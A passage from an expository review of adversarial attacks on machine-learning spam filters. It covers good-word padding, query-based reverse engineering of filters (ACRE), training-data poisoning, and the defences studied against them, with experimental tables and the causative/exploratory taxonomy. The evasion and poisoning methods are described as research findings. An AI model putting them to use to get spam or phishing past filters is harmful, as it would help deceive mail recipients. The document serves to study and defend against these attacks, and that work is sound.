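An attacker who knows the filter's weights needs no queries. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained logistic regression filters on two public collections of 37,822 and 75,419 emails, using a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Adding the seven best words got every spam message past the first filter, and four were enough for the second. They then retrained the filters without negative weights, so no word could count as evidence of ham. This stopped the attack, but accuracy on unaltered mail fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on the first collection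 and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the second.

Naive Bayes has not been the more robust filter in every setting. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes an attack by Gu and colleagues on a naive Bayes filter for text messages, in which adding a single word significantly reduced accuracy. Text messages are short, so an added word has less spam evidence to outweigh.

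### What queries can guarantee

First-N and Best-N are practical methods, but neither comes with a proof that it finds the smallest change that gets a spam message past the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005) studied the problem theoretically in *Adversarial Learning*, calling it adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). Dalvi and colleagues had assumed in 2004 that the spammer knows the filter perfectly, whereas in ACRE the spammer learns about it through queries.

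The spammer has an ideal message, the one that sells best, and every departure from it has a cost. The spammer wants the lowest-cost message that the filter accepts. A type of filter is ACRE learnable if the spammer can always find such a message with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It is ACRE k-learnable if, within the same limit on queries, the spammer can always find an accepted message whose cost is within a factor k of the lowest.

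The guarantees apply when the spammer knows which features the filter uses, can send any combination of them as a query, and starts with one spam message and one legitimate message. The filter must also answer consistently and stay the same between queries. Lowd and Meek proved two results for filters that add up weights, which include naive Bayes.

The first covers numeric features, such as how often a word occurs. The spammer can get as close to the lowest cost as desired by finding the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, then raising or lowering it until the message passes the filter. Changing any other feature gains nothing. The thousand copies of "one" that got an advertisement past POPFile were a crude version of this attack.

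The second covers filters that record only whether a word is present, with each added or removed word counting equally against the attacker. This case is harder because a word with a small weight changes the filter's decision only if the other words bring the score almost exactly to the threshold. Deciding whether any combination does so is as hard as the subset-sum problem, which involves picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Subset-sum is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

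Even so, the spammer can always find a disguise with at most twice as many changes as the best one. The algorithm starts from a message the filter accepts and lists every word in which it differs from the ideal message. It undoes any unnecessary change, then tries to replace two changes with one new change. It repeats both steps until neither gives an accepted message. If the result still had more than twice as many changes as the best disguise, then, leaving aside the changes the two share, some change in the best disguise would have to lower the spam score more than two of the current ones together. The algorithm would have made that swap instead of stopping.

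Decision trees have no such guarantee. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that accepts exactly two messages and blocks everything else, a rule that a fairly small tree can encode. A spammer who knows only the message less useful to him can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of combinations. Trees trained on real mail look nothing like this one, so the worst case is weak evidence of how hard they are to evade in practice.

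Lowd and Meek reused the two Hotmail filters and took a single spam email as the ideal message. The spammer could add or remove words from the 23,000-word dictionary or from one of two 1,000-word lists. They ran each combination of filter and list 1,000 times, and the table shows medians. The cost ratio compares the disguise's cost with the lowest possible cost.

| Words available | Filter | Words changed | Cost ratio | Queries |
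|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

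No disguise had a cost more than 1.5 times the minimum, well within the guaranteed factor of two. A list of 1,000 words did nearly as well as the full dictionary with about a tenth of the queries, and it hardly mattered whether the words were common or random. But the worst run against naive Bayes took almost 6.5 million queries. These figures exclude the runs that never found two messages on opposite sides of the threshold, which were 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek think most of these would have succeeded with a different pair of starting messages.

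*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that a spammer can find a message that gets through, and differs little from the one they want to send, without working out the filter's weights. The method works for any filter whose spam region or ham region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region never leaves it. With D features, and L steps of binary search to reach the desired precision, searching along every feature separately takes on the order of L × D queries. The paper's best method takes about L + √L × D when the spam region is convex, as it is for a filter that adds up weights. The result assumes numerical features and a spammer who can query any combination of values, so it does not cover a filter that only checks whether words are present.

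### Retraining

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and rejected most of them. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but the spammer can hide the words in plausible sentences, for instance by searching the web for paragraphs that contain many of them. A filter could sometimes give wrong answers deliberately, but the spammer can repeat queries and average the results. If the filter errs mainly on messages near the threshold, the spammer can use the errors to locate the threshold.

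Retraining was the defence that worked. Lowd and Meek split the test messages into two halves of 5,000. In the first half, they padded each spam message with random words from a list of 1,000 that First-N or Best-N had found, adding one word at a time until the message got through. If 100 words were not enough, they left the message as it was. They added several copies of each message in this half to the original 500,000 training messages, to give the new messages more influence, and retrained the filters. They then tested the filters on the other half. The table shows how much less spam each filter blocked under attack than the original filter blocked on unpadded mail.

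| Filter | First-N, before retraining | First-N, after | Best-N, before retraining | Best-N, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Naive Bayes | 62.5% | −0.02% | 87.2% | −1.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 99.8% | −0.3% | 99.9% | 0.15% |

A negative figure means that the retrained filter blocked slightly more padded spam than the original blocked without any padding. Stern and colleagues had seen the same mechanism in 2004, when words that appeared in enough spam stopped counting as signs of legitimate mail. Maximum entropy had lost more to the attack and recovered just as well, so it depends more on regular retraining.

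Lowd and Meek called the experiment preliminary, and it favours the defender. The retraining mail was correctly labelled as spam and contained words from the same lists that the test attack used. The spammer did not send new queries to the retrained filter. Lowd and Meek also chose the number of copies, between 1 and 100, by what worked best on the test data. They wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Graham-Cumming was less guarded in a review, reporting that retraining was effective against every type of attack Lowd and Meek had tried.

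The published figures also do not show separately how retraining affected legitimate mail. In the experiment on the Ling-spam collection, learning from padded spam made the filter block far more ham. Retraining on good words carries the same risk because they are by definition common in ham, and these figures cannot rule it out.

Other researchers confirmed the main finding with different mail. Webb, Chitti and Pu (2006), in *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*, used about half a million spam messages and a similar number of ham messages. According to the summary in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008), Webb and colleagues mixed spam with passages from legitimate email, and the accuracy of four filters, including naive Bayes and one based on boosting, fell from as high as 98%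 to between 50% and 75%. Accuracy partly recovered when the filters were trained on equal numbers of normal and mixed messages, with all the mixed ones labelled as spam. Jorgensen and colleagues also found in their own tests that retraining on attacked mail can help.

A commercial filter later faced a similar attack. In March 2020 the US standards agency NIST published a vulnerability in the email filter sold by the security company Proofpoint. The filter wrote its spam scores into message headers, and an attacker who collected enough of them could train a copy of the model and use it to learn how to write emails that score well. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes the filter as giving each word a numerical score. Scores make an attack easier than accept-or-block answers do, because each score shows how far a message is from the threshold.

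Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) recommends that customers keep spam scores from reaching outsiders. The scores could leak when a customer's mail server returned a message sent to a non-existent address, so Proofpoint advises checking first that the recipient exists. Customers can also remove the header that contains the scores. Proofpoint also says that it updates its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also use a newer engine, which adapts to each recipient in real time. On those grounds, it rated the severity 3.7 out of 10.

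## Filters designed to expect altered spam, 2004 onwards

Retraining protects a filter only after padded spam has arrived and someone has labelled it. Researchers have also tried to design filters that recognise altered spam without having trained on any. The first attempt came in 2004, a year before Lowd and Meek measured good-word attacks.

### Filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treat spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. In their experiments, the filter gains 1 for each message it classifies correctly. It loses 1 for each spam message it delivers and 10, 100 or 1,000 for each ham message it blocks. The spammer gains 20 for each spam message that gets through, but loses some amount for every change.

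The usual solution to such a game is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Finding one is generally intractable here, so Dalvi and colleagues analyse a single exchange of moves. The filter starts as ordinary naive Bayes, the spammer finds the best response to it, and the filter then adjusts to that response.

The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings a message's score down to the threshold or below. If these changes cost less than the gain from getting through, the spammer makes them, and otherwise sends the message unaltered. When the spammer can only add words and every word costs the same, the solution is to add the most ham-like words first. Unequal costs make the problem NP-hard, but rounding the weights makes a close approximation quick to compute.

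The filter then revises its estimate of how often spam takes the form of a given message x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) + I(x′) · P(x′ | spam)

The sum covers every spam message x that the spammer would turn into x′. I(x′) is 1 if the spammer would send x′ unchanged, because it already gets through or because disguising it is not worthwhile, and 0 otherwise. The ham probabilities stay the same because the spammer does not alter ham.

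The three-word example from the first section shows the effect. If the filter also counts absent words as evidence and the spammer can add up to two words, every spam message containing "refill" ends up with all three.

| Words in the message | P(message \| ham) | P(message \| spam), original | P(message \| spam), revised | Odds of spam, original | Odds of spam, revised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
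| refill | 0.0048 | 0.2793 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| refill, invoice | 0.0012 | 0.0147 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| refill, meeting | 0.0032 | 0.0057 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| refill, meeting, invoice | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.3000 | 0.4 | 375 |

Ordinary naive Bayes delivers the message with all three words, while the adjusted filter blocks it at odds of 375 to 1 that it is spam. Real messages have too many possible originals to list, so Dalvi and colleagues usually counted only those that differ from x′ by one change. This shortcut underestimates the likelihood of spam, but it worked well in their tests and still gives odds of 26 to 1 in the example.

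They tested the method on the Ling-spam collection, which has 481 spam messages, and on a second collection of 1,431 emails. The spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totalling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. The table gives the Ling-spam results as spam delivered / ham blocked, for the lowest and highest penalties on blocking ham.

| Spammer's changes | Naive Bayes, penalty 10 | Adjusted filter, penalty 10 | Naive Bayes, penalty 1,000 | Adjusted filter, penalty 1,000 |
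|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 94 / 2 | not reported | 165 / 1 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 / 2 | 93 / 0 | 481 / 1 | 164 / 0 |
| Added characters | 477 / 2 | 94 / 0 | 477 / 1 | 165 / 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 / 2 | 164 / 1 | 414 / 1 | 229 / 0 |

Adding words got every spam message past naive Bayes. The adjusted filter missed about as much of this spam as naive Bayes missed when no words were added. It did less well when words were replaced with synonyms, but still far better than naive Bayes.

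Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds. After each round, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the filter's decisions and took good words from it, and the filter adjusted to that model. The adjusted filter beat naive Bayes in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels because the good words changed. Words added in one round became common in spam, so the next model no longer rated them as good and the spammer dropped them. Once they had disappeared from spam, they became good words again.

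### What the game leaves out

The simulated spammer matched the filter's assumptions exactly. Each side knew the other's costs and gains. The spammer also knew every word weight, chose the lowest-cost disguise and assumed the filter was ordinary naive Bayes. Dalvi and colleagues concede that complete knowledge is unlikely in practice, but think each side could make a rough guess.

A spammer who knew about the adjustment could get around it by adding a few more good words than necessary. The formula counts a message as disguised spam only if undoing any one of the changes would get it blocked again, because otherwise fewer changes would have been enough. A message with extra good words fails this test, so the filter falls back on the original estimate and delivers it.

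The adjustment can also do harm when nobody attacks. In the three-word example, the message containing only "refill" has a revised spam probability of zero, because a rational spammer would have disguised it. If a spammer sends it anyway, the filter delivers it. On Ling-spam, with a penalty of 10, naive Bayes caught 387 spam messages, and the spammer could have disguised all of them by adding words. The adjusted filter would deliver all 387 in their original form if it applied the formula literally. Dalvi and colleagues did not report a test on unaltered spam, which would have measured this loss.

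### Judging parts of a message separately

Jorgensen and colleagues split each message into parts and classified it as spam if any part looked like spam, without modeling the spammer's costs. The idea comes from multiple-instance learning, a method first proposed for drug research, where a molecule counts as active if any of its possible shapes binds to the target.

Their filter uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that each part is ham, then multiplies these probabilities:

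P(ham | message) = P(ham | part 1) × P(ham | part 2) × …

If one part has a 3% chance of being ham, the whole message has at most a 3% chance, however many good words the other parts contain. In naive Bayes, those words would go into the same sum as the spam words and could outweigh them. The protection depends on how well the splitting method separates the good words from the spam words.

The simplest method, split-half, cuts the message in the middle. Split-term sorts the message's words into spam-like, neutral and ham-like groups, using the same ratio of frequencies as the raw SpamBayes score. Two other methods, split-projection and split-subtraction, split the message by comparing it with a typical spam message and a typical ham message.

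Jorgensen and colleagues used 36,674 emails from a public collection made for the 2006 TREC spam-filtering evaluation. They sorted these by date into 11 sets, trained the filters on each set and tested them on the next. To simulate an attack, they added up to 500 words to half of the test spam, drawn from the 1,000 words with the highest ratio of ham frequency to spam frequency. Only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 features the filters used. The table shows recall, the share of spam caught, with each filter's threshold set so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam.

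| Filter | No words added | 500 words added |
|---|---:|---:|
| Split-term | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Split-half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Split-projection | 0.938 | 0.607 |
| Split-subtraction | 0.974 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

Since only half the spam contained added words, a recall of 0.500 means that naive Bayes missed almost all the padded messages. The added words barely affected split-term, but the trade-off was that it caught slightly less spam when nobody attacked. Without splitting, the multiple-instance filter behaved almost exactly like ordinary logistic regression, which confirms that the splitting provided the protection.

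Jorgensen and colleagues also tested a filter that discarded the neutral and ham-like parts of each message. Adding good words then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 75.7% of the spam. Fleshman and colleagues later found a similar trade-off when they removed negative weights from their filters.

Split-half was easy to defeat, because spreading the 500 good words through the message instead of putting them at the end reduced its recall from 0.673 to 0.506. Split-term ignores word order, so it was unaffected. But when the spammer knew the training mail and the filter's features, and added every available good word to every spam message, split-term's recall fell to 0.743 and its precision to 0.772. Naive Bayes's recall fell to 0.055 and its precision to 0.276. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes in this test.

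The defended filter differs from naive Bayes in its learning method as well as its use of splitting, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of splitting. Ordinary logistic regression also did badly, which suggests that splitting helped. The experiments cover only attacks that add words. A spammer who misspells or replaces the spam-like words leaves less evidence in any part of the message.

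### Allowing for uncertainty about the spammer

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, revisited Dalvi and colleagues' approach but dropped the assumption that the spammer's costs and beliefs are known. They used adversarial risk analysis, a form of decision theory in which one side assigns probabilities to what its opponent might do.

The filter simulates many possible spammers. Each has randomly drawn gains, costs, appetite for risk and beliefs about what the filter will block, and each chooses the best change to a given message x. The share of simulated spammers who turn x into x′ gives a probability, q(x → x′). If both kinds of error are equally costly, the filter blocks x′ when

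P(spam) × Σ q(x → x′) · P(x | spam) > P(ham) × P(x′ | ham)

The sum includes x′ itself, weighted by the chance that the spammer leaves it unchanged. With complete information about the spammer, each q would be 0 or 1, as in the earlier game. Intermediate values let the filter allow for both altered and unaltered spam. Suppose the three-word filter is designed for spammers who disguise half of the messages they could. The odds of spam are then 188 to 1 for the message with all three words and 29 to 1 for the one with only "refill", so the filter blocks both.

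Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on Spambase. They reduced each email to 54 yes-or-no features, recording which of the listed words and characters it contained, and let the spammer add at most one. They trained on 75% of the emails, tested on the rest and repeated this 100 times with different splits. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, give these averages:

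| Filter and test mail | Accuracy | False positive rate, as printed | False positive rate, probable value | False negative rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Naive Bayes, unaltered | 0.886 | 0.680 | 0.068 | 0.190 |
| Naive Bayes, one word added to spam | 0.761 | 0.680 | 0.068 | 0.500 |
| Defended filter, one word added to spam | 0.919 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.177 |

The printed false positive rate for naive Bayes is almost certainly ten times too high. Spambase is 39.4% spam, so a filter that blocked 68% of the ham and missed 19% of the spam would have an accuracy of about 0.51, not the reported 0.886. A false positive rate of 0.068 gives accuracies of 0.884 on unaltered mail and 0.762 under attack, close to the reported figures. Naveiro and colleagues list a rate of 0.066 for naive Bayes in another test on the same data. The defence therefore reduced false positives from about 7% to 2%, not from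 68%.

Adding one word to spam messages lowered naive Bayes's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but the defended filter was more accurate on attacked mail than naive Bayes was on unaltered mail. Naveiro and colleagues explain that the defended filter is designed for spammers who alter nearly all their spam, so it treats a message that looks like unaltered spam as less likely to be spam and lets through some ham that naive Bayes would have blocked. This benefit depends on spammers behaving as expected. The comparison does not show how the defended filter performs when nobody attacks.

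The simulated spammer's costs and gains matched the averages built into the filter. Naveiro and colleagues made the test harder by varying the spammer's beliefs about what the filter would block. The defended filter's accuracy stayed above 0.87, and it was more robust than a version that treated those beliefs as known exactly. When the spammer behaved as expected, allowing for too much uncertainty made the filter less accurate.

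They also let the spammer add two words, and repeated the test on Ling-spam and on Enron-Spam, which includes mail from employees of the energy company Enron. To save time, they had the defended filter draw a sample half the size of the set of possible original messages.

| Collection | Naive Bayes accuracy | Defended accuracy | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by defended filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
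| Spambase | 0.724 | 0.904 | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 0.534 | 0.824 | 100% | 30.5% |
| Ling-spam | 0.800 | 0.958 | 100% | 5.7% |

These attacks add few words compared with the dozens that Lowd and Meek's spammers added. Defending against larger attacks quickly takes much more computation, because the number of possible originals grows roughly as the number of features raised to the power of the number of added words. Sampling only a tenth of the originals in the one-word test reduced accuracy from 0.919 to 0.841, which was still better than undefended naive Bayes.

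The method also needs a model of how likely each whole message is, which naive Bayes provides and many other classifiers do not. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach*, removed this requirement and, for large problems, proposed simulating attacks during training. Their examples were malware and images, not spam.

### Related tests in 2025 and 2026

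Recent experiments have tested the same problem but not these three defences. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), altering text messages reduced the accuracy of a random forest, a support vector machine and a boosted-tree filter to below 20%. Hotoğlu and colleagues still cited the multiple-instance results in 2025 as evidence of greater robustness to good words.

A related approach tries to undo the spammer's changes before classifying the message. This amounts to guessing a single original message, whereas adversarial risk analysis weighs many possible originals. In one experiment in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), an attack that altered about 22% of the words cut a phishing filter's accuracy from 89.0% to 2.4%. After a program cleaned up the text, the filter correctly classified 406 of the 431 messages that the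 attack had caused it to misclassify. The attack had targeted the filter without the clean-up step, so the result does not show how well the method would withstand a spammer who expected it.

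## The distinction between causative and exploratory attacks, 2006 to 2010

Dalvi and colleagues designed their filter to handle altered messages but not corrupted training mail. People called both attacks "Bayesian poisoning" until researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave them separate names. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced the terms causative and exploratory as part of a wider classification, with a system that detects intruders on a computer network as its main example. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) extended the classification and illustrated it with spam.

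### Three axes and eight classes

The classification describes an attack along three axes:

- Influence. An attack is causative if it affects the training data and exploratory if it does not.
- Security violation. An integrity attack gets spam accepted. An availability attack stops people from using their mail normally, usually by making the filter block ham.
- Specificity. A targeted attack concerns one particular message, and an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of messages.

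The three axes are independent, so two options on each give eight classes. Specificity is a continuous scale, though, since an attacker may care about one message, a few dozen or all of them. In 2006, availability covered any attack that caused enough false positives and false negatives to make the system unusable. The 2010 version ties it mainly to false positives, so each type of violation has its own typical error.

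| Attack | Targeted version | Indiscriminate version |
|---|---|---|
| Causative integrity | Train the filter to accept one planned spam message | Train it to accept any one of many variants |
| Causative availability | Train the filter to block one legitimate message | Train it to block much of the ham |
| Exploratory integrity | Disguise one chosen spam message | Alter several campaigns and see which gets through |
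| Exploratory availability | Flood one person's inbox with replies to forged spam | Flood any of several inboxes, for example across an organisation |

Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, considered causative attacks the more fundamental kind of attack on learning. Only a system that learns from data can be taught the wrong rule, whereas many systems that don't learn also do badly on cleverly altered input, such as a hand-written keyword rule that misses a misspelled word.

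### What each pair looks like in spam

As an example of a causative integrity attack, Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends harmless messages that use the same words, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words are present cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns the harmless message as ham, the sales pitch looks more like ham too. The attack works only if the filter retrains before the campaign begins, and strongly spam-like words such as "Viagra" may be hard to make look harmless. In the three-word example, learning ten ham messages that contain only "refill" would lower that word's weight from +3.40 to +1.10, and the filter would still block a message containing only that word.

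A causative availability attack instead trains the filter to block ham. It relies on the effect from the Ling-spam experiment, where filters blocked more ham after learning from padded spam. A spammer might do this so that users give up on the filter and see the advertisements, or a dishonest business might do it to keep a competitor from receiving orders. Guillion and Graham-Cumming's three messages to POPFile, which made it block one chosen email, were a targeted attack of this kind, and the Berkeley group built stronger ones against SpamBayes in 2008.

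Exploratory integrity attacks include nearly everything spammers were known to do at the time: misspelling spam-like words, replacing them with synonyms and adding good words. Barreno and colleagues list the good-word attacks of 2004 and 2005 as both targeted and indiscriminate, but list Lowd and Meek's work on reverse engineering, which starts from one ideal message, only as targeted. A spammer who tries many altered campaigns must avoid attracting attention by the number of attempts.

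The example for exploratory availability fits its class badly. The attacker sends a large spam campaign with the victim's address in the From line. The victim then receives so many bounce messages, vacation replies and angry complaints that finding real mail among them takes too much work. This attack can succeed even if the filter makes no mistakes. The replies are not spam, so delivering them is correct, and an inbox with no learning filter would fill up in the same way. "Targeted" also has a different meaning here, because the attacker selects an inbox instead of a message.

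Barreno's thesis gives a better example from intrusion detection, in which the attacker sends intrusions that seem to come from an innocent machine and the detector blocks that machine. An attacker could also send many messages with images to a spam filter that analyses pictures, so that the slow processing delays other mail. Barreno and colleagues concede that exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system are uncommon. They suspect that an attacker who cannot influence training has easier ways to deny service.

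Another possible reason is that training is the main way an outsider can change the score of someone else's mail. With the word weights in the three-word example, a legitimate message containing only "meeting" scores −3.00. Adding "refill" would raise the score to +0.40 and get the message blocked, but the attacker does not write that message and normally cannot add a word to it.

### The two games

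Barreno and colleagues also describe each kind of attack as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender chooses a procedure H for turning training mail into a filter. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E for shaping the test messages. In the causative game, the attacker also chooses a procedure A_T for shaping the training mail.

| Step | Exploratory game | Causative game |
|---:|---|---|
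| 1 | The defender chooses H | The defender chooses H |
| 2 | The attacker chooses A_E | The attacker chooses A_T and A_E |
| 3 | Training mail X arrives, unaffected by the attacker | Training mail X arrives, shaped by A_T |
| 4 | The defender trains the filter, f = H(X) | The defender trains the filter, f = H(X) |
| 5 | Test mail E arrives, shaped by A_E | Test mail E arrives, shaped by A_E |
| 6 | Both sides count the cost | Both sides count the cost |

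The cost in step 6 is

Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over the messages in E

Here x is a message, y is its true class and f(x) is the class the filter assigns to it. The other two axes of the classification of attacks determine the cost function C. The defender's cost is high for spam that the filter accepts in an integrity attack, and for ham that it blocks in an availability attack. In a targeted attack, the cost is high for only a few messages.

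The attacker commits to a procedure, A_E, in step 2, before the filter exists, but A_E can use the training data X and the trained filter f in step 5. The information available to it about X and f ranges from none to complete, depending on the situation. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, by contrast, the defender moved last.

An attacker in the causative game does not have to use both procedures. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, note that the attacker in the SpamBayes experiments influences training but cannot control the legitimate messages on which the filter is tested. The victim's correspondents send the mail that the filter misclassifies. Huang and colleagues combine both games into one, in which an exploratory attacker does not use A_T.

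### Why exploring does not require queries

A spammer can carry out an exploratory attack without sending test messages to the filter. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues described these attacks as attempts to discover information, and they listed offline analysis as an alternative to probing. In the 2010 game, A_E may submit messages to f, observe the verdicts and use them to design the next message, but an attacker who already knows enough about the training mail and the learning algorithm can skip this.

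Some of Lowd and Meek's spammers guessed good words from news stories and archived spam and sent no queries, while others ran First-N and sent thousands. Both attacks are exploratory because neither altered the training mail. Probing is common because the filter's verdicts are often easy to get and greatly reduce the number of words a spammer has to add. It may also expose the attacker. Barreno and colleagues speculated in 2006, without testing the idea, that a sudden cluster of messages near the filter's threshold could be a sign of systematic probing. Lowd and Meek's method produces such messages.

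### Both attacks on the three-word filter

In the exploratory attack, the attacker changes the message without changing the filter's weights. Adding "meeting" and "invoice" to a spam message containing "refill" lowers its score from +3.40 to −0.98, so it passes the filter.

In the causative attack, the message stays fixed and the weights change. The attacker sends ten spam messages containing "meeting" and "invoice" but not "refill". The filter learns them as spam, which is the correct label, and now has 110 spam and 100 ham messages. "Meeting" has occurred in 12 of the spam messages instead of 2, and "invoice" in 15 instead of 5. With equal priors as before, the weights become:

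| Token | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---:|---:|
| refill | +3.40 | +3.31 |
| meeting | −3.00 | −1.30 |
| invoice | −1.39 | −0.38 |
| Message with all three (from unrounded weights) | −0.98 | +1.62 |

Suppose a pharmacist writes to a colleague about an invoice for refills and proposes a meeting. The filter would have delivered this message before the attack but blocks it afterwards. The weight of "refill" has fallen slightly, because the word now occurs in a smaller share of the spam. The filter blocks the message only because "invoice" and "meeting" no longer provide enough evidence to outweigh "refill".

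Three attack messages would have been enough to block the pharmacist's email at a threshold of 0. It would take 16 at the stricter threshold of 2.20, which is for a filter that treats a false positive as nine times as bad as a false negative. Mail without any spam-like words is much safer. The score of a legitimate message with only "meeting" and "invoice" rises from −4.38 to −1.68, so the message still arrives, and the attacker would need 35 messages to block it at a threshold of 0.

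Ten messages make up 4.8% of the enlarged training set of 210. By coincidence, this is the limit that a theorem by Kearns and Li gives for a filter that must keep its error rate at or below 5%. Barreno and colleagues cite their result that an attacker with arbitrary control over a share β of the training examples can, in general, prevent a learner from reaching an error rate of ε if

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

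For ε = 0.05 the right-hand side is 0.048. The theorem covers every causative class because it does not distinguish between kinds of error. It describes a worst case in which the attacker may choose false labels. It does not imply that a particular filter will fail at 4.8%, or be safe below that share on the mail it receives.

### When a padded message becomes training data

Retraining blurs the distinction between causative and exploratory attacks, because messages a filter has classified may later enter its training set. Barreno's diagram of the learning process includes this step. In terms of the games, the test mail E from one round becomes part of the training mail X in the next.

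Suppose the spammer sends the disguised message with all three words. It scores −0.98 and reaches the inbox, so the exploratory attack succeeds. The recipient marks it as spam and the filter trains on it, which raises the score of the same three words to −0.39. A second copy still gets through, but after the filter trains on that copy too, the score rises to +0.05 and the filter blocks the third. Training on the padding has weakened the good words, as happened when Lowd and Meek retrained their filters. It has also made the filter block the pharmacist's email, which contains the same three words. After ten such copies the score would be +1.91, higher than in the deliberate causative attack because these messages also contain "refill".

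The outcome reverses if the filter trains on its own classifications. It then learns the first disguised message as ham, which lowers the weight of "refill" from +3.40 to +2.72 and the three-word score to −1.72, so the same email helps later spam get through.

The spammer may only have wanted to deliver an advertisement, but the 2010 paper defines influence by what the attacker can do and treats intention under specificity. Anyone who can send mail to a filter that retrains on everything therefore has causative power, whether or not they plan to use it. It is clearer to classify a padded message's effects separately. Its effect on its own score is exploratory, and its effect on the scores of later messages is causative. If the filter never retrains, the message has only the exploratory effect.

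Repeated training also gives a deliberate attacker more opportunities. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues worked this out for a detector much simpler than a spam filter. It accepts any point within a fixed distance, or radius, of the average of its training data, and then retrains on the points it has accepted. The attacker tries to drag the accepted region towards a point that the detector currently rejects. If all the data come from the attacker, who supplies M points over T rounds of training, the region can move by at most

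T − (T − 1) × M^(−1/(T − 1)) radii

With 16 points, the attack moves the region 1.94 radii over two rounds and 3 radii over five. It needs far more points when the detector starts with legitimate data. If there are N legitimate points, moving the region one radius takes at least 1.72 × N attack points, and moving it two takes at least 6.39 × N. The calculation does not apply to word counts, but it is consistent with the 2004 observation that a filter trained on years of earlier mail changes slowly.

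### The newer terms: evasion and poisoning

Researchers now usually speak of evasion and poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) still used the older terms before using the word "poisoning", describing causative attacks as manipulating the training data and exploratory attacks as exploiting the classifier. NIST based its taxonomy AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), on the newer terms. For systems that classify or predict, it defines poisoning as an attack during training and evasion as altering a test input so that a deployed model gets it wrong.

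Poisoning therefore corresponds closely to causative attacks, and evasion to exploratory integrity attacks. The rest of the classification matches less closely, as the spam examples show. The right-hand column shows how NIST's definitions apply to those examples.

| Attack on a spam filter | Barreno and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Add good words to spam | Exploratory integrity | Evasion (integrity) |
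| Train the filter to accept one planned spam message | Causative integrity, targeted | Targeted poisoning (integrity) |
| Train the filter to block one legitimate message | Causative availability, targeted | Targeted poisoning (integrity) |
| Train the filter to block much of the ham | Causative availability, indiscriminate | Availability poisoning |
| Slow the filter down with images | Exploratory availability | Closest to an energy-latency attack (availability) |
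| Flood an inbox with replies to forged spam | Exploratory availability | No clear equivalent |

Barreno and colleagues' classification differs from NIST's mainly in how it treats an attack that blocks a single legitimate message. Barreno and colleagues classify a violation by the type of error, so blocking ham is an availability attack however few messages it affects. In NIST's taxonomy, an integrity violation makes the model produce the output the attacker wants, while availability poisoning degrades the model for everyone. Blocking one chosen email is then an integrity violation, just like getting one chosen spam message delivered. This grouping suits a model that sorts images into many classes, where no particular error has a special status, but in a spam filter it obscures the difference between losing a legitimate message, such as a job offer, and receiving an unwanted advertisement.

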